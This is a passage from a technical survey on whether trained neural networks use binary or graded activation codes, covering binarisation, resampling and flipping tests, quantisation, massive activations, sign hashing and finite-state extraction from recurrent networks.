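*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) plotted activations from three depths of Llama-3-8B. The inputs to attention layers and MLPs looked roughly Gaussian. Values inside these layers looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off steadily on both sides. Neither shape has a gap between near-zero and large values, though histograms of a whole layer could hide gaps in single units.

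Learned features are usually near zero too. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) examined a feature that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their". Of 128,000 activations, 99% were smaller than 0.00002, and the rest formed a tail of larger values. Other features' activations had roughly the same distribution. The autoencoder had no cutoff that set small values to zero, but it computed features by multiplying weighted sums together, which makes small values even smaller.

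### Near-discrete features in a model of 3D shapes

*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou et al., 2026) makes the most direct claim that a large trained network has on/off features. The paper studies Dora-VAE, a model designed to compress a 3D shape and then reconstruct it (*Dora*; Chen, Zhang et al., 2024). The model's encoder turns points sampled from an object's surface into a set of vectors, and its decoder uses these vectors to predict whether any given point in space lies inside the object.

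Miao and colleagues encoded 53,000 objects, using 4,096 vectors of 64 numbers for each. They trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with 512 features, of which eight were active per vector on average. Most features represented position, and each of these was active in one or more bands along an axis, like stripes across the object. Three graded features, one for each axis, could also have represented position.

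To see how the decoder used these features, they removed one feature at a time from an object's vectors, taking each out in 20 equal steps and measuring the reconstruction error after each step. They did this for 16 features per object, or 848,000 removals in total. The error typically followed an S-shaped curve, barely changing at first, then rising quickly and levelling off. The features that mattered most to the reconstruction had the sharpest transitions. In one example, parts of a shape vanished and reappeared elsewhere without passing through the positions in between.

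Miao and colleagues also recorded the transition point, where the error had risen halfway. For features with little effect on the reconstruction, the distribution of transition points had two peaks, one on each side of the middle. But each feature had only one peak when plotted separately, so the two peaks came from pooling the features.

They suggest that the model shifts interference onto its less important features, which moves their transition points away from the middle. To check whether the autoencoder could have caused the shift, they tested what best predicts a feature's transition point. The size of the feature's effect on the error explained 18% to 19% of the variance, while its average activation and how often it was active explained at most 6% each. This is evidence against one kind of artefact in the transition points, but it doesn't test whether the features are discrete.

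The autoencoder could have produced the stripes. The BatchTopK cutoff, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), can create a gap by itself, like the threshold of a gated autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders can also cut a continuous quantity into pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained them on points spread evenly around a circle, and each feature became active on its own arc. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), the number of features allowed to be active affects whether a small group of features captures such a continuous shape or many unrelated features share it. A result from Miao and colleagues also suggests this kind of cutting. When they matched up the features of autoencoders trained on different subsets of the data, the average similarity fell from 0.42 with 256 features to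 0.21 with 1,024, which they attribute to the many possible ways of dividing up space.

The S-shaped curves are harder to explain as an artefact of the autoencoder, because they depend on Dora-VAE's decoder. But the error measure and the task could account for much of their shape. If the decoder's output changed in proportion to the amount removed, the squared error would still start out flat, reaching only 1% of its final value after a tenth of the feature was gone. It would level off at the end because each point is either inside or outside the object, so the error around a wall can't grow once the wall has disappeared from the reconstruction. However, each curve combines the effects on many vectors, which may change after different amounts of the feature are removed, so the individual transitions could be sharper than the curves.

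There are also reasons to expect real discreteness. Dora-VAE adds Gaussian noise to its vectors during training, which can favour well-separated values. Miao and colleagues propose that training gradually specialises a feature to the inputs where it is strongly active, because those inputs update its direction most. But the encoder also receives a positional encoding of each point's coordinates, usually a set of sine and cosine waves, which are already striped. Training the same kind of autoencoder directly on these encodings would show whether the stripes require Dora-VAE.

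## Testing by replacing values: quantising, resampling, swapping and flipping

Histograms and probes can't show which properties of an activation later layers use. To find out, an experimenter has to change activations in a trained network, run the remaining layers on the changed values and measure the effect on the output. Five such tests are relevant to binary codes. All of them need a threshold for each unit and the unit's mean values when on and when off. The experimenter should estimate these from inputs not used in the tests, so that they don't fit the test data by chance.

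### The five procedures

1. Binarise: replace each activation that is on with that unit's mean on-value, and each one that is off with its mean off-value.
2. Add levels: repeat the test with 4, 8 and 16 levels per unit, and plot the loss against the number of levels.
3. Resample magnitudes: give each unit that is on the value it took on another, randomly chosen input where it was also on.
4. Swap magnitudes: keep the magnitudes from one input, but move them onto the units that are on for another input.
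5. Flip: set some units that are on to their mean off-value, and some that are off to their mean on-value.

Binarising and resampling both remove information about magnitudes, but resampling disturbs the layer more. If a unit's on-values have a standard deviation of 0.5, replacing them with their mean causes an average squared change of 0.25. Resampling causes twice that, because the old and new values both vary. But resampling gives each unit a value it does take, whereas the mean may fall where the unit has few values or none.

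If a unit is on for only one of the two inputs, the other input has no on-value to swap in, so swapping requires a rule for choosing one. One option is to match the on-values by rank, so that the unit with the largest activation on the second input receives the largest value from the first, and so on. This is easiest when both inputs have the same number of units on, as in a TopK autoencoder.

One way to flip a unit is to multiply its activation by −1, as Göring and colleagues do to test the sign code in image classifiers. In a ReLU layer, this turns 2 into −2, which a ReLU never outputs, and doesn't change a neuron that is off, because its activation is 0. Another way is to give units that are on their typical off value, and units that are off their typical on value, which avoids both problems.

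### What each kind of code predicts

In the table below, "answer" means what the network computes, such as the top predicted word, and "strength" means how much, such as that word's probability.

| Test | Binary code | Graded code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarise | output barely changes | output changes | same answer, wrong strength |
| Add levels | no gain beyond 2 | loss keeps falling | answers stop improving at 2, loss keeps falling |
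| Resample magnitudes | output barely changes | output changes, usually more than after binarising | same answer, random strength |
| Swap magnitudes | output matches the input that supplied the pattern | output follows the new values, whichever input they came from | answer from one input, strength from the other |
| Flip | large change | no more change than from other replacements of the same size | answer changes |

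The earlier cat-and-dog network, in which A is on for dogs, B is on for cats and the active value grows from 2 to 4 with the animal's size, shows why one test isn't enough. For a small dog, with A = 2 and B = 0, the tests give:

| Next layer computes | Unchanged | Binarised | With a large cat's magnitude | Both neurons flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B (graded) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A − B (mixed) | 2 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
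| 1 if A > 1, otherwise 0 (binary) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Binarising this photograph's activations distinguishes the binary network from the graded and mixed networks, but gives the same results for those two. Flipping distinguishes the graded network from the mixed one. The graded network's output rises from 2 to 3 when both neurons flip, but only because a typical on-value is larger than the on-value for this dog.

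The curve of loss against levels is harder to read than it looks, because finer rounding causes smaller errors in any network. With the levels in the best possible places, the average squared error, as a share of the unit's variance, is:

| Levels | One Gaussian hump | Two equal humps, six standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 4 | 12% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 0.95% | 0.35% |

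Suppose a layer uses a graded code, the distribution of each unit's activations has a single peak, and the extra loss is proportional to the squared quantisation error. If quantising the layer to two levels raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.20, then 4, 8 and 16 levels should give losses of about 3.06, 3.02 and 3.01. If the layer uses a binary code instead, the loss should be close to 3.00 at two levels and stay there as levels are added.

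### The recovered share

A rise in loss means little without a comparison. The usual one is an ablated network, in which the experimenter has removed the layer's information by setting every activation to a fixed value. The recovered share is then

(ablated loss − tested loss) / (ablated loss − clean loss),

where the clean loss is that of the unmodified network. If the clean loss is 3.00, the ablated loss 4.00 and the binarised loss 3.20, the recovered share is 0.80 / 1.00 = 80%. A share of 0 means that binarising does as much damage as ablation, and 100% means that it does none.

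A high share can hide a serious drop in performance. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In the example, it rises from 20.1 to 24.5 when the model is binarised, an increase of more than a fifth. Calculating the share from perplexities instead of losses would give 87% for the same network.

A graded code can also score well. If the extra loss is proportional to the squared error, and ablation replaces each activation with its unit's mean, two levels recover 64% of the loss for units with one Gaussian hump and 90% for units with the two humps in the table. A result should exceed these figures before it counts as evidence for a binary code.

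Scores from the same formula aren't comparable if their baselines differ. *PLoQ* (Tahmasebi, Pellauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a "recovered fraction" of 46% for a new way of rounding the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to about 4 bits. The baseline is a rival method with a perplexity of 7.09, compared with 6.84 for the new method and 6.53 for unrounded activations. If the baseline were an ablated network instead, both methods would probably score close to 100%.

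### Zero ablation, mean ablation and massive activations

Zero ablation sets every activation to 0, while mean ablation sets each one to its unit's average. Zero ablation often increases the loss more, because later layers may rely on a unit's average value as they would on a bias. The recovered share therefore depends on the type of ablation. If mean ablation gave a loss of 3.50 in the example instead of 4.00, the same binarised network would recover only 60%.

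*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to four values per text in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B were far larger than the rest. The largest averaged about 2,560, while the median size was 0.2. These values always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting them to zero in one layer made the perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values left both measures almost unchanged, and zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses these massive activations as constant biases.

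If a layer contains massive activations, using zero ablation as the baseline makes the share of loss recovered nearly meaningless. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing only the massive activations raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. With that as the baseline, a binarised network with a perplexity of 10 would recover about 90% of the loss, even though its perplexity had doubled.

Massive activations could also be mistaken for a binary code, because switching them off severely harms the model's performance but replacing them with their means has no effect. The large values at the first token are there whatever the text, so they can't carry information about it. Before counting a unit as evidence for a binary code, an experimenter should check that it changes state between inputs in a way that matters for the task.

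Very large activations can also ruin a quantisation test. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a common method for language models that spaces 16 levels evenly between the smallest and largest values in a token's vector. If one value were near 2,560 and another near −1,510, the levels would be about 270 apart, and almost everything else in the vector would round to the same level. The model would fail because the levels were too far apart, not because its other activations need more than 16 levels. Giving each unit its own levels avoids this.

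### Other choices that change the result

Binarising one layer at a time usually raises the loss less than binarising them all. Suppose that binarising any one of 32 layers raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.02, while ablating that layer raises it to 4.00. Binarising then recovers 98% of the loss that ablation adds. If the increases add up, binarising every layer gives a loss of 3.64. The total could be lower if later layers correct some errors, or higher because each layer receives unfamiliar inputs and may switch on the wrong units.

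To prevent units from switching on or off wrongly, the experimenter can record the on/off patterns in an unmodified run and impose them at every layer. Göring and colleagues do this when they randomise magnitudes, but when they flip signs, they let the changes affect later layers freely. They call the two tests deliberately asymmetric. However, the unmodified network used exact magnitudes to compute the recorded patterns. If the modified network still gives the right answer, the patterns are enough once they are known, but the network might have needed the magnitudes to compute them.

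A fair comparison between resampling and flipping also requires changes of similar size. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, half of them on, with off-values of 0 and on-values averaging 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Resampling all 500 on-values moves the layer by a total squared distance of about 250. Flipping 200 units moves it by about 1,800, so flipping would probably do more damage even if the code were purely graded. To match the distance from resampling, the experimenter should flip only about 27 units.

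Even then, raw distance can be misleading. Setting the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B to its mean typically moves it by about 140, hundreds of times the size of a median activation, yet this has almost no effect. Changes can also be compared after dividing each one by how much that unit normally varies, and a result that holds under both measures is more convincing.

Normalisation layers can hide a change or spread it to other values. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP. LLaMA models do this by dividing the vector by its root mean square, so doubling every value doesn't change the input to the attention layer or MLP that comes next. A test that scales all magnitudes by the same factor would therefore miss a graded code that depends on their ratios.

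Binarising can also change a vector's length. If on-values follow the positive half of a Gaussian, replacing them with their mean makes the vector 20% shorter. The experimenter can restore the original length, or fix the normalisation factor at its value from the unmodified run. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BWTA*, make a similar correction while training networks with fewer and fewer levels. Zeroing massive activations changes the length much more. Given the sizes Sun and colleagues report, normalisation would then make the rest of the first token's vector at least five times as large, so this rescaling may cause some of the damage.

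Later layers may also compensate for the change. The recovered share is lower if they replace some of the information that ablation removed, because this reduces the ablated loss, and higher if they correct errors from binarising. The experimenter can measure the tested layer's direct effect on the output by fixing the outputs of later layers at their values from the unmodified run. The difference between this result and the ordinary one shows how much the later layers contribute.

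Finally, replacement can create activations that no real input produces. Suppose two neurons always have equal magnitudes because both track brightness, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0 on real inputs, but resampling the two neurons separately makes it nonzero. This could disrupt the network even if magnitudes never affect its output on real inputs. Taking all the replacement values from one input with a similar pattern reduces the problem. Random flips can also create unnatural activations, so a fairer test replaces the whole pattern with one from another real input.

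### Training a network with binary activations

All five tests apply to a network that has finished training. Training a network with binary activations from the start instead tests whether a binary code is good enough for the task.

In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) replaced every weight and hidden activation with +1 if it was zero or more and −1 otherwise. This step has no useful gradient, so they trained with a substitute, the straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back unchanged if the value before the step was between −1 and 1 and sets it to zero otherwise. They also kept a real-valued copy of each weight so that many small updates could add up to a change of sign.

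On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their best network had an error rate of 0.96%, compared with 0.94% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their best network had an error rate of 10.15%, while three ordinary networks ranged from 7.62% to 11.68%.

A binary code can therefore suffice for these tasks. But the weights had to adapt to the step during training, so the results aren't evidence that ordinary networks use such a code. The same problem arises when an experimenter binarises a trained network and then trains it further, because the network may recover by learning a new code.

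A group of strictly binary units can carry a graded quantity, as the rat neurons that fired one spike or none did. In *Quantized Neural Networks*, Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016) describe a random version of the binarising step. A unit with a value r between −1 and 1 outputs +1 with probability (r + 1)/2 and −1 otherwise, so its average output is r. They argue that in a wide layer the rounding errors of many units largely cancel when the next layer adds them up. For example, the average output of 1,000 independent units with r = 0.2 is typically within about 0.03 of 0.2. Binarising each unit would change nothing because its output is already binary, so the first test couldn't detect the graded quantity.

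### Low-bit activations in language models

Engineers reduce the precision of activations to save memory and computation, and their results give some idea of how many levels language models need. NVIDIA now trains large models mostly in NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which each number is one of 15 values multiplied by a scale shared across a small block of numbers. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way on 10 trillion tokens closely matched one trained with 8 bits. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) extended the method to 25 trillion tokens, with weights, activations and gradients all in NVFP4.

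*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, trained in 4-bit precision. To estimate how much low precision raised the loss, NVIDIA continued training copies of the partly trained model in 16 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than theirs on average. However, the last 15% of its layers, the attention projections and several other parts stayed at higher precision throughout.

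Those exceptions seem necessary. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. With the last 15% of the network in 16 bits, the model's final loss was within 1.2% of that of a model trained entirely in 16 bits.

Rounding an existing model's activations makes its predictions worse. For Llama-3.1-8B, Tahmasebi and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.25 in 16 bits and 6.53 after rounding the weights and stored attention data to 4 bits. Rounding the activations as well with their method, which keeps some directions at 8 bits, raised perplexity to 6.84. Much of the error came from a few directions with very large values, and these directions differed between prompts.

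These results are compatible with all three kinds of code. Sixteen levels may be enough for a graded code, particularly if interference already blurs the exact values. The shared scale in NVFP4 also preserves graded information that the 4 bits leave out.

Poorly placed levels can cause failures that have little to do with the code. *BWLA* (2026) reports that with 6-bit activations, which allow 64 levels, earlier methods for models with binary weights fell to about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing would give the same score. Other models work well with 16 levels, so these failures are unlikely to be due to a graded code that needs more than 64.

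Below 4 bits, the cost rises quickly. Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, trained language models of up to 800 million parameters with low-bit weights and activations. They expressed the cost as the size of an ordinary 16-bit model that would perform equally well:

| Bits per weight and activation | Equivalent size, as a share of the actual size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 43% |
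| 4 | 70% |
| 8 | 102% |

By this measure, a 1-bit model with 800 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 16 million. Quantising the weights causes some of this loss. But when Panferov and colleagues quantised only the weights, 2 bits gave the best performance for a given model size, compared with 4 bits when they quantised both weights and activations. Activations therefore seem to need more levels than weights do.

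One reason may be that so many activations are near zero. Ding and colleagues found that 57% of the values in one part of a network rounded to zero just before the last step, which reduced them to two levels, +1 and −1. That step turned these tiny values into large ones of opposite sign. The team therefore kept zero as a third level, and their version of BERT scored 3.5% below the original on average across a set of language tasks.

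Using "off" (0) and "on" as the two levels also keeps zero as a possible activation. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) gives such a rule for a model the size of BERT-base. An activation x becomes α if x is at least β + α/2, and 0 otherwise. Training sets both α and β, so this is the binarising test with a learned "on" level and threshold, in a network that has adapted to them.

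Many low-bit methods round mixtures of neurons rather than individual neurons. *BitNet v2* (Wang, Ma and Wei, 2025) reduced the activations of a model with 7 billion parameters and three-valued weights from 8 bits to 4, and perplexity rose only from 9.14 to 9.24. Before rounding the values inside each attention layer and MLP, it applied a rotation that mixes the coordinates and spreads the largest values across them. Without the rotation, training with 4-bit activations failed in the paper's smaller models. QuEST uses the same kind of rotation, then multiplies the rounded values by a scale calculated from the activations. In its 1-bit models, each bit therefore gives the sign of a mixture of many neurons, and the scale preserves the activations' overall size.

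## Why surviving binarisation does not prove a binary code

If binarising a layer with thousands of neurons barely changes a network's outputs, the layer may still carry a continuous quantity rather than act as a set of switches. A continuous quantity can survive binarisation if enough neurons carry it. Each bit only places the quantity on one side of some boundary, but thousands of bits with different boundaries can determine it quite precisely. The neurons with staggered thresholds described earlier do this for a single number, and the same thing happens with whole vectors.

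### How much 1,024 signs reveal about an angle

Let u and v be two vectors with an angle t between them. Pick a random direction r and record only the signs of the dot products r·u and r·v. The signs differ when the hyperplane perpendicular to r passes between u and v.

Only the part of r that lies in the plane of u and v affects these signs, and it is equally likely to point anywhere around a circle. The sign of r·u is positive on the half of the circle centred on u, and the sign of r·v is positive on the half centred on v. Since one half is turned by t relative to the other, they disagree on two arcs, each of width t. Therefore

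P(signs differ) = 2t/2π = t/π.

With k independent hyperplanes, multiplying the fraction of differing signs by π gives an estimate of the angle t between two vectors. *Differential Privacy with Random Projections and Sign Random Projections* (2023) gives the variance of this estimate as t(π − t)/k and credits the t/π rule to Goemans and Williamson (1995) and Charikar (2002). With 1,024 hyperplanes, the standard deviation is 90°/√1024 ≈ 2.8° for a right angle and about 1.3° for an angle of 10°. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval*, a 2024 textbook, presents these signs as a hash, a short code for finding similar vectors quickly.

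A neuron's threshold also defines a hyperplane, in the space of the previous layer's activations. Trained neurons don't have random directions, but their signs can still preserve angles if the directions are varied enough. When a sign code is too long to compare efficiently, Göring and colleagues shorten it using random hyperplanes. They multiply the code by a random matrix of +1s and −1s and keep the signs of the 2,048 results.

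One-bit compressed sensing goes further and reconstructs a whole vector from signs. In *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors*, Jacques, Laska and colleagues (2011) studied how well the signs of M weighted sums determine a vector with at most K nonzero entries. They proved that the worst-case error can't shrink faster than K/M, and that random weights come within a logarithmic factor of this rate. These signs don't reveal the vector's length, since doubling the vector leaves them unchanged. But neurons have biases, so the hyperplane where a neuron switches on needn't pass through zero. *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations* (2011) extends the method to shifted hyperplanes, where the fraction that separate two points indicates the distance between them. The on/off pattern of a wide layer can therefore preserve length as well as direction.

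### A graded layer that passes

Suppose a layer has n units, each of which computes hᵢ = aᵢ·x, where x is a vector of length 1 and the entries of aᵢ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The next layer multiplies each hᵢ by aᵢ·q, where q is another vector of length 1, and averages the results. For large n, this average is close to the cosine of the angle between x and q. The code is graded by construction, since each unit's activations form a single hump around zero and the output depends on their exact sizes.

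Replacing every positive activation with 1.25 and every negative one with −1.25 typically changes the output by 0.76/√n, where n is the number of units. With 1,024 units the change is 0.024, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the layer would pass most binarisation tests. With 16 units it is 0.19. Resampling the magnitudes doesn't reveal the graded code either. If each of 1,024 units keeps its sign but takes a random magnitude from its own distribution, the output typically changes by only about 0.04 after rescaling.

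The errors average out because x has far fewer dimensions than the layer has units, so many units carry overlapping information. Having many units isn't enough by itself. If all the units varied independently, the correlation between the weighted sums before and after binarisation would be √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, however wide the layer.

*The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (Anderson and Berg, 2017) uses the same geometry to explain why networks with binary weights and activations work. The dot product of a random Gaussian vector with its own signs is the sum of its absolute values, which is about 0.80n for n coordinates. Both vectors have a length of about √n, so the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.80 and the angle is about 37°. That is small for a high-dimensional space, since two random vectors in 1,000 dimensions are nearly always between 85° and 95° apart.

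Anderson and Berg tested this on an image classifier trained by the method of Courbariaux and colleagues, which keeps a continuous copy of each binary weight. In every layer except the first, the continuous and binary weights produced highly correlated weighted sums. Binarising the activations also preserved the sums. When they shuffled the activations to destroy the relationships between them, the correlations in the higher layers fell substantially. The agreement therefore depended on structure in the data as well as on the 37° angle.

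In a language model, for example, an attention head decides how much weight to give an earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector with that token's key vector. *RaBitQCache* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average key, rotates the result randomly and stores only the signs and a few scalars per key. The resulting estimate of the dot product is unbiased, and its error shrinks as 1/√D for keys with D coordinates. For D = 128, the estimated cosine between query and key is typically off by at most about 0.07. The system then selects the smallest set of tokens that should receive a chosen share of the attention, which requires the sizes of the scores, not just their order. It still fetches the full-precision keys for those tokens, but the signs preserve a graded quantity well enough to make the selection with almost no loss of accuracy.

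### Controls that tell the cases apart

**Rotate before binarising.** In a binary code, the individual neurons matter, because each one is a switch. In the example above, they don't, and any other set of axes would work equally well. An experimenter can test this by subtracting the layer's mean, applying a random rotation, binarising the rotated coordinates and rotating back. Rotation mixes many units together, so the new coordinates are roughly Gaussian whatever the original distributions were. For a wide layer whose units vary independently, the squared error, as a share of the variance, is:

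| Activations of each unit | Binarise the neurons | Binarise after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| exactly two values, equally often | 0% | 36% |
| one Gaussian hump | 36% | 36% |
| one Gaussian hump after ReLU, threshold at zero | 53% | 36% |
| on 10% of the time, with on-values of 3 ± 0.5 | 3% | 36% |

If binarising the neurons does much less damage than binarising after rotation, the neurons' own on/off states matter. But a mixed code that also uses the differences among the on-values could just as well produce the result in the last row. If the layer is wide enough, even an error of 36% may average out before it reaches the output. Both versions would then pass, and the control would be uninformative.

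Testing layers with few units can help distinguish a graded code from a binary one. The damage from binarising a graded code should fall roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer, whereas a binary code should survive at any width. The experimenter can train networks of different widths, or restrict the next layer's input to a small subset of the units. Binarising a few units while leaving the rest intact doesn't work, because the others can carry the same information. Göring and colleagues calculate that the part of a classifier's score that depends only on signs can grow in proportion to width, while the part that depends on magnitudes grows at most as the square root of width. They found that signs were sufficient only in networks that were both wide and deep. A single hidden layer was not enough even with 4,096 neurons, so averaging over many units can't be the whole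 explanation.

A wide layer with random weights is a sign hash, so its on/off pattern preserves much of the information about which inputs are similar. An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline. The experimenter can train one readout on its full activations and another on their signs, then do the same for the trained network. If using only the signs reduces readout accuracy by the same small amount in both networks, the result is not evidence that training produced a binary code.

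**A stronger test changes the magnitudes together while keeping the sign pattern fixed.** In a wide layer, independent resampling is a weak test because the random changes cancel, which coordinated changes avoid. In the example layer, an x perpendicular to q gives an output near 0. Doubling the magnitude of every unit that contributes positively to the output, and shrinking the rest almost to nothing, raises the output to about 0.64 without changing any unit's sign. If the code were binary, the output would stay the same. Real inputs may never produce such magnitudes, so it is again safer to take them all from one real input with a nearly identical pattern.

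### Finite-state machines in recurrent networks

Researchers had a similar dispute about recurrent networks in the 1990s. They trained networks to recognise regular languages and tried to extract the corresponding finite-state machine from each network. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the procedure. The researcher records the hidden activations after every symbol, groups them into a finite number of states, notes which state follows which for each symbol, and merges states that behave identically. The simplest grouping is binarisation, which turns (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) into (1, 0, 0), but the number of possible groups doubles with every added unit, so many researchers used clustering instead.

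Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1994), argued that the extracted machine may be a product of how the network is measured. Two states of a machine are the same only if they give the same outputs for all future inputs, but nearby activations may behave differently later. Kolen showed this with a network of three tanh units that outputs A if the first unit is negative and B otherwise. A thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01 were on both sides of the output boundary after seven steps, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the network's whole range of activity. A researcher who treated the ball as one state would find that it sometimes led to A and sometimes to B, although the network is deterministic.

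Kolen's other example is a dot moving steadily around a circle. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes "l" if it is in the left half and "r" if it is in the right. Dots with different speeds produce runs of different lengths, but each run of r's is followed by a run of l's whose length differs by at most one. A machine needs unlimited memory to check this for runs of any length, but a single stack is enough, so these sequences form a context-free language. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the machine has to compare three runs, and a single stack is no longer enough. The same system therefore appears more complex when the observer uses three regions instead of two.

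A companion paper, *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994), used an untrained network as a control. Earlier researchers had trained networks on strings from the Reber grammar, a small finite-state grammar from psychology experiments, and took the resulting clusters of hidden states to be learned. Kolen fed the same strings to a network with two state units and random weights, and found similar clusters. Each input symbol shrinks the space of possible states and moves it to a particular region, so states end up grouped by the most recent symbols. Because the last two symbols determine the current state of the Reber grammar, these clusters match the grammar's states automatically. The argument is weaker for languages that require a longer memory, because the same shrinking gradually erases the effects of older symbols.

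One response was to make the states discrete during training. Zeng and colleagues (1993) did this with a step function. Das and Mozer assumed that the true states were discrete but corrupted by noise, and built a network that learned to recover them. Kolen objected that the step function produces the clusters in Zeng's network, so finding them there is no evidence about ordinary networks.

In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Manolios and Fanelli (1994) tested networks on strings much longer than those used in training. They found that after enough training a network can become a true finite-state machine, because its states settle towards stable points. The noise theorems for recurrent networks support this, since a network that amplified tiny differences could not recognise a language reliably under noise.

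Later researchers checked the extracted machines for conflicts, where two activations in the same cluster lead to different clusters after the same symbol. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports none, and attributes this to the network being continuous, so that nearby states lead to nearby states. The absence of conflicts is good evidence for the strings tested, but continuity doesn't guarantee that longer strings will produce none, since Kolen's three-unit network is continuous too.

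Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, set a stricter test by converting recurrent networks into Python programs automatically. Their method checks whether the hidden states form clusters that represent bits or points on a lattice that represent integers. For a lattice, it looks for a matrix A and a vector b such that every hidden state is approximately

h = Ak + b,

where k is a list of integers. In one dimension, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all separated by multiples of 1.5, so they become 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, representing the output bit and the carry bit. The resulting program was the standard carrying method, and Michaud and colleagues proved that it adds any two binary numbers correctly.

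The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, counting only programs that were right every time. The failures make the successes more convincing because they show that the method doesn't find a discrete description of every network. On some tasks, noise and nonlinearity distorted the lattice too much. On others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the networks used continuous variables. Still, a correct program doesn't prove that the network ignores small deviations from the lattice. Testing that would require moving each hidden state to its nearest lattice point and running the network onwards from there.

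### How the choice of bins changed an information measurement

The choice of levels also affected a debate about how networks learn. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network first fits its training data and then compresses, meaning that its hidden layers lose information about the input. They suggested that compression helps networks generalise. Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with ReLU units and saw no compression. They attributed the original finding to the network's tanh units, whose outputs level off near −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the information incorrectly.

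Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, explain why the measurement is difficult. The dataset had 4,096 inputs. If a layer gives each input an even slightly different activation vector, it contains the full 12 bits needed to identify the input. To get a more informative answer, researchers sorted the activations into bins, which treats nearby values as equal. But the number of bins limits the result. A layer of two neurons can hold at most 9.8 bits with 30 bins per neuron, but 16 bits with 256.

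Lorenzen and colleagues reproduced both original findings using 30 bins for tanh units and 100 for ReLU. Using 30 bins for ReLU gave impossible estimates, because some later layers seemed to contain more information about the correct answer than the earlier layers that supplied their input.

They then trained networks with 8-bit activations. Because the networks themselves computed with these discrete levels, the information could be calculated exactly. The output layer compressed in both the tanh and ReLU networks. The last hidden layer also compressed in the tanh networks, but no hidden layer did in the ReLU networks. So the original result was not just an artefact of binning, but the critics were right that it doesn't hold for every network. Binarising a trained network has the same weakness as binning, because the experimenter chooses the levels and the network may not use them.

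### Failing because the levels or scale are wrong

A network that fails a binarisation test may still use a binary code. The simplest reason is that the test may use the wrong threshold. For example, a neuron that switches between 2 and 3 is always positive, so keeping only its sign would lose the bit it carries.

Even a sensible choice of levels can change the scale of the output. Göring and colleagues prove that, if only a neuron's sign is known, predicting the mean magnitude for that sign gives the smallest squared error. In the example layer, this gives levels of ±0.80 instead of ±1.25. But these levels shrink the output by 36%, because the errors in the activations are correlated with the weights applied to them. This makes no difference if the next layer only picks the largest of several such outputs, but if it checks whether the cosine exceeds 0.5, a true value of 0.7 becomes 0.45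 and fails. Anderson and Berg's network avoids this because a normalisation step after each weighted sum removes any common factor. Li and colleagues correct the scale by storing a separate factor for each key.

The effect of binarisation also depends on the choice of axes. The first layer of Anderson and Berg's network receives patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, but three directions account for 90% of the variance. The two most important are uniform colours, which affect all nine pixels alike, so binarising pixel by pixel would mostly repeat the same few bits. Anderson and Berg attribute the first layer's weaker correlations to how the data is aligned with the pixel axes, and suggest rotating such data before binarising it.

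Discrete states can also be spread across neurons. Michaud and colleagues found that networks usually store integers along directions that are not aligned with individual neurons, with an offset. Suppose one neuron outputs b₁ + 2b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are bits. It takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and no single threshold preserves both bits. Binarising the neuron would therefore destroy part of the network's state, even though that state is discrete.

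When a layer fails the binarisation test, an experimenter can keep the weights fixed, fit one scale and one offset for the whole layer on separate data, and repeat the test. If this restores the output, the problem was the two values originally used to replace the activations. Fitting many more numbers is risky because the adjusted network might start using a code that the original didn't have.

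## Image classifiers: keeping the signs and discarding the magnitudes

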